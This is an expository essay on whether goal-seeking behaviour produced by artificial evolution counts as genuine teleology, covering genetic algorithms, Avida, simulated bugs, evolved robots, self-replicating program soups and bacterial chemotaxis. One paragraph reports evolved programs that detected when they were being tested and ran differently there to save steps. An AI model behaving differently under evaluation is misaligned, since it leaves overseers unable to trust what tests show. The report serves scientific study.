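# Whether goals produced by artificial evolution count as genuine teleology

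## What would make a goal genuine?

Teleology is the fact that something exists or happens for the sake of an end (*telos* in Greek), or the explanation of it by that end. Such explanations are common in everyday speech: a knife is sharp because it is for cutting, bees huddle to keep warm, the heart beats to move blood. Since antiquity, philosophers have argued over which of these explanations describe something in the thing itself and which describe only the mind of a maker or an onlooker.

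In artificial evolution, a genetic algorithm repeatedly scores, selects, copies and varies a population of encoded candidate solutions. It can produce a program that steers a simulated creature towards food, although no programmer wrote food-seeking into it. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* also moves towards food, and nobody wrote that behaviour either. Yet many people would say that the bacterium is seeking the sugar, while the program only behaves as if it were seeking something. People have had this intuition about bacteria since they first learned of them. *Twists and turns* (Armitage, 2024) recounts that when Antonie van Leeuwenhoek described bacteria in 1676, he took them for living creatures because they moved fast and "with purpose".

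A system has genuine teleology if it is directed at an end of its own, rather than one projected by an observer or merely borrowed from a maker. People grant this to the bacterium and deny it to the program. Someone who says that a river wants to reach the sea is projecting an end onto it. A dishwasher really is for cleaning plates, but that end belongs to the people who built and bought the machine.

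### Functions and goals

A function is what a part or behaviour is for, as opposed to the other things it happens to do. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make the noise that a doctor listens to. A function also sets a standard, so a heart that pumps weakly is doing its job badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), philosophers usually expect a theory of function to show how functions explain things, distinguish functions from accidental usefulness (noses hold up spectacles), and leave room for malfunction. Not everyone accepts the last requirement. The philosopher Robert Cummins analyses a function as a part's contribution to some capacity of a larger system, which leaves no room for malfunction. On his view, a heart with a hole in its septum, too leaky to keep the body supplied, lacks the function rather than failing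 at it.

Goal-directedness, by contrast, is the tendency of a whole system to reach an end state from varied starting points and despite disturbance. The standard example is a thermostat wired to a heater. Tugby, in *Teleology*, mentions the bimetallic strip that senses the temperature. Its two metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends with the temperature and opens or closes the heater's circuit. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will bring the room to that temperature from 12 degrees or from 17, and will bring it back after someone has opened a window.

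Breaking the strip shows the difference between the two notions. The system no longer tends towards 20 degrees, so it is no longer goal-directed. The strip still has the function of gauging temperature, which is why it makes sense to call it broken. A knife has a function but is not goal-directed, since it does nothing to bring a cut about. An animal has both. Its heart has a function, and the animal as a whole keeps its body temperature nearly constant through warm and cold weather.

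Some philosophers tie functions more closely to goals. On the theory Tugby favours, something performs a function exactly when it contributes to a goal of some system, so explaining functions requires first explaining goals. Tugby sets a low bar for goal-directedness. Thermostats and house plants arguably meet it, and perhaps even the water cycle does. But Tugby does not take all such systems to be purposeful agents, and hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat wants a warm room.

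### Purposes from outside and from inside

The dishwasher's kind of purpose has long served as a model for the whole of nature. In Plato's *Timaeus* a divine craftsman, the demiurge, makes the cosmos from the pattern of an eternal form because he wishes everything to be as good as possible. This purpose is external, since the end explains the world because a mind had that end in view. Johansen argues in *From Craft to Nature* that Aristotle kept craft as his model but took the ends of natural beings to operate in those beings, independently of any creative intelligence, which makes their purpose immanent.

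Johansen draws the contrast in two ways, by the source of the change and by who benefits. A builder has to impose the form of a house on timber, whereas a child grows into an adult by its own agency, with some help from its surroundings. Houses benefit their residents and bridles benefit riders, but an oak's leaves and roots benefit the oak itself. The dishwasher is external on both counts, because engineers gave it its pump and spray arms, and the clean plates benefit the people who eat off them rather than the machine.

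Some cases fall in between. A doctor who treats himself both produces the cure and benefits from it, though Aristotle regards this as a coincidence, since most doctors treat other people. Plato's account of the eyes in the *Timaeus* is harder to classify. A god provides eyes so that human beings can observe the heavens and become more rational, so the maker is external but the benefit goes to the one who sees. Where an end came from is therefore a separate question from whom it serves. An evolved program raises both questions, because a programmer was involved somewhere in its origin and because it is not obvious that anything could be good or bad for it.

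An immanent purpose need not be conscious. Aristotle remarks that craft does not deliberate, which Johansen explains with the example of a baker who may wonder how long to let the dough rise on a cold day but does not work out afresh how to make bread. Scholars dispute this reading of the remark, but if skilled production can aim at an end without deliberation, a plant's lack of deliberation does not show that it has no end. David Charles objects that Aristotle conflates two models. A conscious agent can notice that circumstances have changed and take another route to its goal, while a process without awareness may follow one fixed pattern whatever happens around it. This objection is fair, but it mainly concerns flexibility, which even a thermostat has to a small degree.

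According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernst Mayr listed four reasons why biologists have distrusted talk of purpose: it seems to assume a special life force, to need causes that work backwards from the future, to conflict with mechanical explanation, and to attribute minds to things that have none. The second objection sounds the most damaging, because a meal that has not yet happened cannot make a bacterium swim. Tugby answers it by pointing to purposes that are never fulfilled. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it stays in a drawer forever. There is then no future cut to cause anything, so the statement about its function must concern, at least in part, what the knife can do now. Likewise, a current may sweep a bacterium away before it reaches the sugar, but its swimming still had causes, all of which came before the swimming.

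Most philosophers who now defend teleology in biology therefore look for facts about organisms, past or present, that would make statements about purpose true without involving a mind. Others doubt that such facts exist and hold that all biological purpose, including the bacterium's, is a way of speaking.

### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* is a good standard of comparison because biologists know its behaviour in detail. It swims by turning several thin helical filaments, called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describes two kinds of movement, runs and tumbles. In a run, the motors turn counterclockwise and the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curving path. In a tumble, the motors turn clockwise and the filaments work independently, so the cell jerks about in place before setting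 off in a new, more or less random direction.

The usual figures are about 1 second for an average run and 0.1 second for an average tumble. Both durations follow an exponential distribution, so the shortest are the most common. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* reports characteristic times of 0.64 seconds for runs and 0.19 seconds for tumbles, based on 2,551 cells of a standard laboratory strain.

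The cell wanders when the water has no chemical gradient. When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises in one direction, runs up the gradient last longer, while runs down it keep their ordinary length. The cell's direction after each tumble is still roughly random, so it isn't steering, but the longer runs up the gradient add up to a drift towards the source, called chemotaxis. In Berg's simulations, the cell drifted at 1.7 micrometres a second, about 8 per cent of its swimming speed. Collisions with water molecules also turn the cell as it swims, by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, so no run can hold its course for long.

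*E. coli* compares concentrations over time. A larger animal might compare the concentration at its front with that at its back, but a swimming cell always absorbs more molecules in front, so every direction would register as an improvement. Berg describes an experiment in which an enzyme generated an attractant throughout a uniform solution. The rise in concentration was enough to lengthen all the runs, whichever way the cells were heading, even though no place in the liquid was better than any other.

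Experimenters measured the span of the comparison by fixing cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor spun the body instead, and giving them brief pulses of attractant from a fine pipette. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reports the result: the past second counts positively, the three seconds before it count negatively, and the cell responds to the difference. For small stimuli one can write this as

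$\Delta b(t) \propto \int_0^4 K(s)\,c(t-s)\,ds$

Here $b$ is the fraction of time the motor turns counterclockwise, $c$ is the concentration, and $s$ is the number of seconds before the present, $t$. The weighting $K$ is positive for the latest second and negative for the three seconds before that. Its positive and negative areas are equal, so a steady concentration, high or low, produces no response.

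The chemistry behind this weighting has a fast part and a slow part, as *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) explains. Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. The altered CheY diffuses to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, which causes the cell to tumble. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active and the cell tumbles less often. Two other enzymes, CheR and CheB, slowly add or remove methyl groups on the receptors until the effect of the bound attractant is cancelled. Binding therefore reflects the current concentration, while methylation reflects the concentration a few seconds ago. Mutants without CheR and CheB make no short-term comparisons, and after a small step in concentration they fail to return to normal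 over as much as 12 seconds.

Biologists call this resetting of the receptors "adaptation", which can be confusing. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, distinguish it from adaptation of the organism, which means keeping essential conditions such as temperature or acidity within the limits of survival. An organism could do this by moving, without resetting its receptors.

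The cell uses the matter and energy it gets from food to build catalysts, which process more matter and energy. In a prolonged shortage this organisation breaks down and the cell ceases to exist. With enough food it grows and divides. Colin and colleagues estimate that building and running the swimming apparatus takes up to several per cent of the cell's protein and energy, and *E. coli* makes less of it when the food is already good. They also report that within a given class of chemicals, the strongest attractants tend to be the ones the cell preferentially consumes.

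However, swimming is less closely tied to eating than this suggests. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that some chemicals attract *E. coli* although it cannot metabolize them, and that some it metabolizes extensively do not attract it. He concluded that the steering depends on receptors rather than metabolism. Egbert and colleagues cite later work that found attraction to glycerol, one of Adler's examples of a food that failed to attract, and a response to oxygen that depends on metabolism. Even so, a cell can swim up a gradient of something useless to it. Anyone who credits *E. coli* with the purpose of finding food has to allow that it can be wrong about where food is, or at least that its behaviour can fail to lead it to food.

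Berg also simulated the swimming rules on a computer. The simulated cell had an internal variable, set by the recent trend in concentration, that he suggested one might call "happiness". He wrote that its track on the screen gives the impression of a bloodhound following a scent. The simulated cell did not eat or divide, and few people would say that it was looking for anything. People who attribute a purpose only to the living cell must therefore be relying on more than how it moves.

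Philosophers have proposed several criteria for a genuine goal. On the selected-effect account, a trait's function is the past effect for which traits of its kind were selected, so a goal would be genuine if it had the right history of selection. On a rival view, flexible behaviour is enough, and a system has a goal if it reaches the same end from varied starting points and despite disturbance, whatever the system's origin. A stricter version also requires a self-model, an internal state that the system uses to predict its own body or behaviour. Others require the system to produce or repair the conditions of its own continued existence, an idea with roots in Immanuel Kant's account of organisms as natural purposes. Some hold that a system has goals only if it has a good of its own, so that the standard of success or failure comes from the system itself and not from a designer, a user or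 an observer.

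## How does artificial evolution produce goal-seeking behaviour?

Berg's simulated bacterium moved like a bloodhound because Berg had programmed it with the real cell's swimming rules. In artificial evolution, the programmer instead sets up a process that produces the rules of behaviour over many generations. The best-known such process is the genetic algorithm, which the American computer scientist John Holland set out in his book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). Holland was interested in adaptation wherever it occurs, though engineers have mostly used his method to search for good designs.

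### The steps of a genetic algorithm

The programmer first needs an encoding, a way of writing each candidate solution as a string of symbols (its genome). Suppose the candidates are controllers for a simulated vehicle that drives around a flat world scattered with food. Researchers call a simulated creature like this, with sensors, a controller and motors, an animat. The vehicle's sensors have four possible states: food on the left, on the right, on both sides, and on neither. In each state the vehicle can turn left (L), turn right (R) or go straight (S). A genome lists one action for each state, in that order, so there are $3^4 = 81$ possible genomes.

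The algorithm starts from random genomes and scores them. The rule for scoring is the fitness function, and here it simply counts the units of food that a vehicle finds in a fixed time. Take an invented population of four:

| Genome | What the vehicle does | Food found | Probability of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSS | Turns away from food on either side | 2 | 0.1 |
| RRRS | Turns right whenever it senses food | 4 | 0.2 |
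| LLSS | Turns left if food is on one side only | 6 | 0.3 |
| LSSL | Turns left for food on the left, and circles left when it senses none | 8 | 0.4 |

Selection comes next. Under fitness-proportional selection, also known as roulette-wheel selection, a vehicle's chance of being the parent in any one draw is its share of all the food found:

$P_i = \dfrac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$

The four vehicles found 20 units between them, so the best has a probability of 8/20, or 0.4, of being picked on each draw. If the computer draws four times to make the next generation, the best vehicle gets 1.6 copies on average and the worst gets 0.4. In a population this small, the best vehicle still has a 13 per cent chance of leaving no copies. Some programmers prefer tournament selection, in which the computer picks a few candidates at random and usually copies the fittest.

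Crossover then cuts two selected genomes at the same point and swaps the ends. If the cut falls after the first symbol, LSSL and RRRS produce LRRS and RSSL. A vehicle with the genome LRRS turns left when food is on the left and right when food is on the right, a combination neither parent had. Its sibling RSSL turns away from food on the left and will probably do badly.

Finally, mutation occasionally replaces a symbol at random. Without it, some behaviours could never appear. For instance, none of the four starting genomes has an R in last place, so copying and crossover alone could never produce a vehicle that turns right when it senses nothing. The computer then scores the new generation in the same way, and the cycle repeats.

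### How "food left, turn left" spreads

In the example, the two vehicles that turn left for food on the left are the ones that found 6 and 8 units. They make up half the population, but their combined probability of selection is 0.7. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the population has a certain symbol in a certain place, selection alone changes the expected fraction to

$p' = p\,\dfrac{\bar f_{\text{with}}}{\bar f}$

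where $\bar f_{\text{with}}$ is the average score of the vehicles that have the symbol and $\bar f$ is the average of the whole population. Here that gives $0.5 \times 7/5 = 0.7$. If vehicles with the rule went on averaging 7 units and the others 3, its share in a large population would reach about 0.84 after another generation and 0.93 after one more.

The programmer wrote a list of sensor states, a list of actions and an instruction to count food, but not the rule "food left, turn left". That rule spreads because vehicles that happen to have it eat more, since turning left usually brings a vehicle closer to food on its left. If someone crossed the motor wires, so that the command L made the vehicle turn right, the same algorithm would instead spread the rule that pairs food on the left with R.

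With only 81 genomes, a programmer could test every one or guess the best, so evolution isn't really needed here. It is needed in larger cases, where there are too many genomes to test one by one. In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) gave each simulated bug the same kind of table, but with 1,024 sensor states and 256 possible moves. There are about $10^{2466}$ such tables.

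### Chosen winners and written scores

The vehicle evolved by explicit selection, in which the computer uses a score the programmer wrote to select which candidates to copy. Implicit selection has no such score, and entities are selected by whether they persist and copy themselves. Several arrangements fall between a person choosing every winner and a programmer choosing none.

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved images using a person's preferences as the method of selection. The computer displayed pictures, each drawn from a formula, and a viewer picked the ones they liked. The program then mutated and recombined the formulas of the chosen pictures to produce the next set. This is very close to what a pigeon breeder does. The viewer didn't need to know in advance what they were looking for, or be able to say what made one picture better than another.

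A fitness function replaces the viewer with a rule. Taylor (2002), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems by Evolved Constraints*, used a pattern of letters on a grid of 34 by 12 cells as the target. Each genome could set certain cells, while fixed rules updated the rest. Its score was the percentage of relevant cells that matched the target. The best score in 500 runs was 84.8%, with the letters just about legible. Taylor suspected that pushing evolution towards a fixed picture was a mistake, and proposed a version in which patterns would simply persist or perish on the grid.

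Robots evolve the same way if the experimenter scores their behaviour. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes robots that begin with random genes and behave at random. The experimenter then selects genomes by, for example, how fast and straight a robot moves or how often it bumps into things.

Even so, a written score does not determine everything that will evolve. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, review a 1996 experiment in which Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved a controller for the Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across. The fitness function rewarded speed and avoiding obstacles. The robot's simulated battery drained steadily, and the trial ended if it ran out, but driving over a black patch on the floor recharged it instantly. The fitness function included neither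 the patch nor recharging. Robots still evolved to return to the patch periodically, because they added to their score at every step and could score more by lasting longer.

Adami (1995) argued that a system with an external fitness function can never learn anything outside the boundaries the function sets. The charging robot shows that those boundaries can be wider than the function's wording suggests, but it is not quite a counterexample, because recharging raised its fitness only through speed and obstacle avoidance. Whether the resulting goal belongs to the robot or to the experimenters is also disputed.

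### Avida: rewards for programs that copy themselves

Avida is a software platform for experiments on evolution, in which the evolving organisms are computer programs that copy themselves. A program's genome is a loop of instructions of 26 possible kinds. The program executes the instructions in order, and some of them copy the genome one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. The offspring takes over its parent's cell or a neighbouring one, killing any program already there. Programs that run faster leave more copies, without a separate routine to rank the programs and copy the best.

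In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how a complicated ability can evolve from nothing like it. Programs needed "energy" to execute instructions. Each received some in proportion to the length of its genome, and could speed up its supply by performing logical operations on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The only logical instruction available was nand, which returns 0 where both inputs are 1 and returns 1 everywhere else. A program had to build every other operation out of nands, together with instructions for moving data around. The researchers rewarded nine functions, and doubled the reward for each additional nand that a function requires:

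| Function | Fewest nands needed | Energy supply multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT; NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND; A OR NOT B | 2 | 4 |
| OR; A AND NOT B | 3 | 8 |
| NOR; XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", returns 1 wherever the two input strings agree. A program could earn each reward only once in its lifetime, and its rewards were multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions would gain energy $2^{25}$ times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

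Every population began as 3,600 identical copies of a hand-written ancestor. Of the ancestor's 50 instructions, 15 copied it and 35 did nothing. It could perform none of the nine functions, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest. After about 16,000 generations, calculated at the ancestor's rate of reproduction, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU.

The computer kept complete records, so Lenski and colleagues could trace the ancestry of each program that evolved EQU. In the population they examined most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. The program then had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. All but one of the newly evolved instructions among those 35 had been in place before any program performed EQU, and many of them served simpler functions. The mutation immediately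 before EQU knocked out NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it in the program that performed EQU, that function disappeared.

They then changed the rewards. In 36 variants they left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, and 124 of 360 populations (34 per cent) still evolved EQU, against 46 per cent with all rewards in place. The difference was not statistically significant. No particular stepping stone was necessary. In the last control they rewarded only EQU, and none of the 50 populations evolved it, even though they went through more genomes on average than the fully rewarded populations.

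Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that rewarding the simpler functions had unfairly favoured the result. They replied that Darwin's theory requires such rewards, since it explains complex organs by way of simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good defence of Darwin, but the control also shows how much the programs' abilities depended on a list of rewards that people had drawn up. Avida combines the two kinds of selection, because the programs copy themselves but the researchers decided which calculations would make copying faster.

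### Adaptation without a stated goal

The philosopher Bedau and the physicist Packard distinguish extrinsic adaptation, which has an explicitly specified goal, from intrinsic adaptation, which has none. In intrinsic adaptation, what counts as an improvement depends on the surroundings and the rest of the population, so it changes as the population changes. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* illustrates the same contrast with the cheetah, which runs very fast. Natural selection requires only some advantage over rivals, not speed in particular, and stealth or a different metabolism might have provided one.

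Bedau and Packard's own bugs adapt intrinsically. They live on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, on which lumps of food land at random places. A bug loses 10 units of food at each time step just for being alive, and 10 more for each unit of distance it moves. It dies when its store runs out, and it produces two offspring when the store reaches 1,000 units. At the start, three quarters of the entries in its table say "do nothing" and the rest are random. No part of the program ranks the bugs, but a bug whose table takes it to food will live longer and reproduce more. (The same paper proposes to measure teleology by the rate at which a population takes up useful new genes.)

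The rule that 1,000 units of food make two offspring could be seen as a hidden score, since the programmer wrote it and it makes food valuable in this world. But it doesn't reward bugs simply for collecting food. A bug that collected food quickly but used it up on long journeys would gain nothing, and how much a bug gains from a given cell depends on which other bugs have been there first. In the vehicle example, by contrast, one more unit of food always means a better chance of selection.

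### Robots whose controllers spread by contact

Bredeche and Montanier (2010), in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, removed even the link between food and offspring. They simulated 100 small wheeled robots, each controlled by a neural network (a set of weighted connections from sensors to motors) whose weights make up most of the robot's genome. As a robot drives about, it broadcasts its genome to any robot within a short range. At the end of each generation of 400 steps, it deletes its own genome, picks one at random from those it has received, and uses a slightly mutated copy as its new genome. If it has received none, it stops and waits for an active robot to come past.

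Each robot chooses at random among the genomes it receives, so a genome's prospects depend on how many robots it reaches. A genome that makes its robot sit in a corner will usually vanish. *Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2018), which builds on this method, notes that genomes are still selected for their ability to spread, though not for a fitness value.

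Bredeche and Montanier gave the robots unlimited energy for the first 75 generations, then made it scarce without changing the algorithm. Each robot now used one unit of energy per step, could store 400, and gained 100 from each food item. The number of active robots dropped and then recovered. In later generations the robots travelled further and circled less, and under some conditions they drove towards food that they had detected. Eating earned them no score or offspring, but it kept them moving, so they met other robots.

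The evolved robots did not gather as much food as they could have. Their energy balance stayed near zero, which was enough to keep going, and Bredeche and Montanier suggest that further harvesting would have led to fewer encounters. To test whether later controllers were better at surviving, they took ten genomes from different generations, gave each to ten robots and let them compete without mutation. Over more than 1,000 such contests, genomes from later generations usually did better.

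In three of the 100 runs, the whole population died out after the switch. Robots that ran out of energy were given more, though they did not get their old genomes back. Without this help, more populations would have died out. The experimenters also built genome transmission into every robot, so no controller had to evolve it.

### Replicators from random code

People wrote the ancestor programs in Avida and in Tierra, an earlier system by the biologist Thomas Ray, to copy themselves. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without an ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs run in a variant of a very small programming language, in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In every round, or epoch, the computer joins programs into random pairs, runs each pair as a single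 program and splits the result back into two. Programs can overwrite themselves and each other while they run. The system has no fitness function, no task and no built-in copying of programs.

In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. A replicator overwrites its neighbour with its own code, so the next round contains two of them, and their number grows quickly. Whether replicators arise depends on the programming language. None arose by itself in SUBLEQ, which has just one instruction and for which the shortest replicator the researchers managed to write took 60 bytes. None arose in a variant where 25 bytes sufficed, either. When the researchers planted a replicator in these soups, it often took over.

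Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attributed the replicators mainly to programs modifying themselves and each other. They had good reasons for this. Replicators took over about as often without random mutation, and only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 epochs, when more would be expected if the random starting code already contained replicators. But they could detect a replicator only once it had spread. In *BFF*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that recognises single replicators. On average, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs in the interacting soup, compared with 29 million among purely random strings. But when the researchers drew half of the bytes in the random strings from the instructions, the first appeared after only 450,000 strings, and a further small adjustment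 reduced this to 94,000.

So interaction is not an especially good way to find replicators, at least in this language. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search in another language. Knierim and colleagues do confirm that replicators need interaction to spread. Their faster search relied on people who knew which bytes would be useful, so it restored some of the guidance that the original experiment had removed.

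These replicators copy themselves onto whatever is next to them and don't seek anything in their surroundings. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks to a soup of 32-byte programs written for the Z80, a real microprocessor. The soup had 32 regions, each with its own polynomial for programs to calculate. A program that gave correct answers for three test inputs interacted with another program with a probability of 1, minus a deduction for slow calculation, while one that failed had a probability of 0.3. Solving the task did not copy anything, so a program that solved it but could not copy itself would eventually be overwritten by one that could.

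Replication and arithmetic both evolved from random code. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for arithmetic. As in Avida, solving simpler tasks helped with harder ones. Isolated populations, each working on one polynomial, together solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, even with 32 times as many programs per task. Regions that occasionally exchanged programs did much better.

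Cicala and colleagues had thus brought back a human-specified goal, though in a weaker form than a fitness function that triggers copying. When they increased the deduction for slow calculation, some programs began to behave differently in the test than in an interaction. One of the processor's registers (a small memory cell) held the input during the test, usually a nonzero number, but always held zero during an interaction. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that checked this register and stopped early if it was not zero, which saved steps in the test and left their copying intact. The researchers had put the number there as an input to the polynomial, but these programs also used it to distinguish the test from an interaction.

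## Is a history of selection enough for purpose?

In the vehicle example, the rule "food left, turn left" spreads because vehicles with it find more food. Many philosophers of biology would say that this history determines what the rule is for. On their view, called the selected-effect account, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping, unlike the heart's noise, helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce.

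The account developed from the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 proposal that a thing's function is a consequence of its being there that also explains why it is there. This definition is too broad, as Christopher Boorse argued with the example of a leaking laboratory hose. The leak persists because the escaping gas has knocked out the scientist who would have mended it, but nobody would say that releasing gas is the leak's function.

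Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in two 1991 papers, tied functions to copying and selection. For Millikan, an item with a function is a copy of earlier items that did the same thing, and it exists partly because they did it. For Neander, a trait's function must be an effect that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce, and so caused selection to favour the genes behind the trait. On either view, a leak that wasn't copied from earlier leaks has no function.

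Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, condense several such definitions into one. Suppose that some individuals in a population have inherited a trait from ancestors that also had it. The trait has the function of producing an effect F if and only if:

1. Some ancestral population contained both the trait and an alternative to it.
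2. The trait made some ancestors more likely to produce F than individuals with an alternative were.
3. Producing F gave some of those ancestors more offspring than they would have had with an alternative.
4. Selection for the trait, because of the advantage that came from F, has influenced how common the trait is now.

The vehicles meet all four conditions. Two of the four starting genomes had an L in the first position and two had an R. The L took a vehicle towards food on its left, which gave that vehicle more food and a better chance of selection than an R would. The expected share of L then rose in the next generation. On this account, the function of the L is to take the vehicle to food on its left, and that would be true even if nobody watched the simulation.

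Condition 3 excludes traits that spread only because they were inherited along with useful ones. The best of the starting vehicles, LSSL, also had an L in last place, which made it circle left when it sensed no food. The expected share of that symbol rose too, from 0.25 to 0.4, but perhaps only because it shared a genome with the useful L. A programmer can test this by changing the last symbol to S and running the vehicle again in the same world. If LSSS finds just as much food, the circling contributed nothing and has no function. Biologists can rarely rerun an ancestor's life with one gene changed. Lenski and colleagues came close to this in Avida, where they could remove a program's instructions one at a time and look up the ancestors it had inherited them from.

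### Malfunction and lost functions

The account allows for malfunction because a trait gets its function from what its ancestors did, not from what it can do itself. If someone crosses a vehicle's motor wires, the L will turn it away from food on its left. The rule still has the function of taking the vehicle to food, so it has malfunctioned, whereas on Cummins's analysis it would only have lost one capacity and gained another. Millikan describes such cases in terms of Normal conditions, the conditions in which a trait's ancestors performed the function. These need not be common. Fertilising eggs is the function of sperm even though most sperm never meet an egg.

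A mutation from L to R is harder to classify because the mutant has an R rather than a faulty L, and the R never had the function of leading vehicles to food on the left. One could still call the vehicle defective by attributing a function to its whole control table, which it inherited from ancestors whose tables led them to food.

Traits can also outlive their usefulness. Ostriches inherited wings from ancestors that flew, but ostrich wings are not for flying. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths therefore proposed in the 1990s that only recent selection counts. For Griffiths, "recent" means a period long enough that a trait contributing nothing would have started to degenerate. Suppose the programmer begins to reward vehicles for avoiding food. On this view, the old rule will keep its function for a while, although it now lowers the score of every vehicle that has it.

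### Purposes of hardwired bugs

Bedau and Packard made a similar idea measurable in their population of simulated bugs. They call a behaviour telic, or purposive, if it occurs because it is beneficial. A mutation that makes a bug jump towards food helps that bug at once, but the jump becomes telic only when its usefulness is part of the reason later bugs still jump that way.

A bug senses the food in its own cell and the four cells next to it, and distinguishes four levels in each, so its table has $4^5 = 1{,}024$ entries. Each entry is a strategy gene, which specifies a jump of 0 to 15 units in one of 16 directions. A bug can eat at most 50 units of food at a time. It uses 10 units per time step and 10 more per unit of distance, so a bug that jumps four units to a full mouthful only breaks even, and a jump of 15 units uses more than three mouthfuls. Bugs that keep making long jumps to empty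 cells will starve, and their genes will disappear.

Bedau and Packard gave every gene in every bug a usage counter, which starts at zero and goes up by one whenever the bug uses the gene. Offspring inherit the count along with the gene, but if the gene mutates the count returns to zero. A successful gene can thus accumulate uses over many generations. Let $N(t,u)$ be the fraction of all genes in the population that have exactly $u$ uses at time $t$. The fraction with at least $u$ uses is

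$P(t,u) = \sum_{u' \ge u} N(t,u')$

and the population's evolutionary activity is the rate at which this fraction falls at a chosen threshold, $u_0$:

$A(t) = -\left[\dfrac{\partial P(t,u)}{\partial u}\right]_{u=u_0}$

Since the counts are whole numbers, the fall is $P(t,u_0) - P(t,u_0+1)$, which equals $N(t,u_0)$. For example, if 6 per cent of genes have at least 75 uses and 5.8 per cent have at least 76, the activity at a threshold of 75 is 0.002. Bedau and Packard used 75 as their threshold because useless genes had mostly disappeared by that many uses. On a plot of usage against time, the genes that passed the threshold formed rising bands, which Bedau and Packard called activity waves. The more often the bugs used a group of genes, the more steeply its band rose.

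They argued that these waves are evidence of purpose. Using a gene generally means moving, and moving uses up food, so a gene that bugs keep using for many generations must on average bring in more food than it uses. It persists because of what it does for the bugs that have it. Genes that tell a bug to stay put use no food on movement, but a bug that stays put without food also starves. A bug cannot deliberate or choose, and it has only one possible response to any given sensory state. Bedau and Packard nevertheless count that response as purposive if the bug has the gene because the same response fed its ancestors. They place such behaviour at one end of a spectrum, with conscious deliberation at the other.

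They also considered whether a harmful gene could collect uses by sharing a genome with better ones. They replied that activity waves last far longer than a generation, so chance is unlikely to account for them. This is more persuasive for a wave as a whole than for each gene in it, since a wave could contain a gene that contributes little. To find out whether a gene contributes, one would have to change it and see how the bug fared, as with the vehicle's circling.

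It is fairly clear what counts as a benefit in the bugs' world, because Bedau and Packard took a bug's welfare to consist in surviving and reproducing. But one could also attach usage counters to scientific articles, counting citations, or to the rules of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to their neighbours. Bedau and Packard did not think that any waves in those counts would be enough to show purpose. Each system needs its own argument that the persistence of its parts has some value. Bedau holds that all teleology requires a good of this kind. The vehicle needs such an argument too, because a vehicle that finds nothing drives on until its time is up and loses only a chance of selection.

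The activity measure registers new genes as they prove useful, so it does not show how much purposive behaviour a population contains, either. Bedau and Packard imagine an ecosystem that has reached a stable state and stopped evolving. Its activity would fall to zero, although its animals would still hunt and feed for the same reasons as before.

In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997), Bedau, Snyder and colleagues tested whether artificial populations keep producing adaptations as life on Earth has. They used Evita, a system of self-copying programs that resembles Avida, and a later version of the bugs model. Fossils do not record how often an animal used a gene, so the researchers needed a simpler statistic. They counted how long each component had existed and added up the counts for all components present. The components were genotypes in the two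 models and families of organisms in the fossil record. One fossil data set covered 7,111 families, and another covered 3,358 families of marine animals.

To separate adaptation from luck, they also ran neutral versions of the models, with the same birth and death rates but randomly chosen parents. Total activity in the neutral versions was negligible by comparison. In the normal models, activity levelled off after some early improvements, and populations then drifted among equally good genotypes. In the fossil record since the Cambrian, total activity and the number of families grew faster than linearly.

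Bedau and colleagues suspected that organisms in nature keep creating niches for one another, while the models allowed hardly any interaction. They acknowledged that recent fossils are easier to find, which exaggerates the rise, and that life on Earth could still be in an early phase of improvement. But their comparison concerns how long new adaptations keep appearing, and a bug whose ancestors survived because of a certain jump has the relevant history whether or not its population is still evolving.

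### Selection without copying

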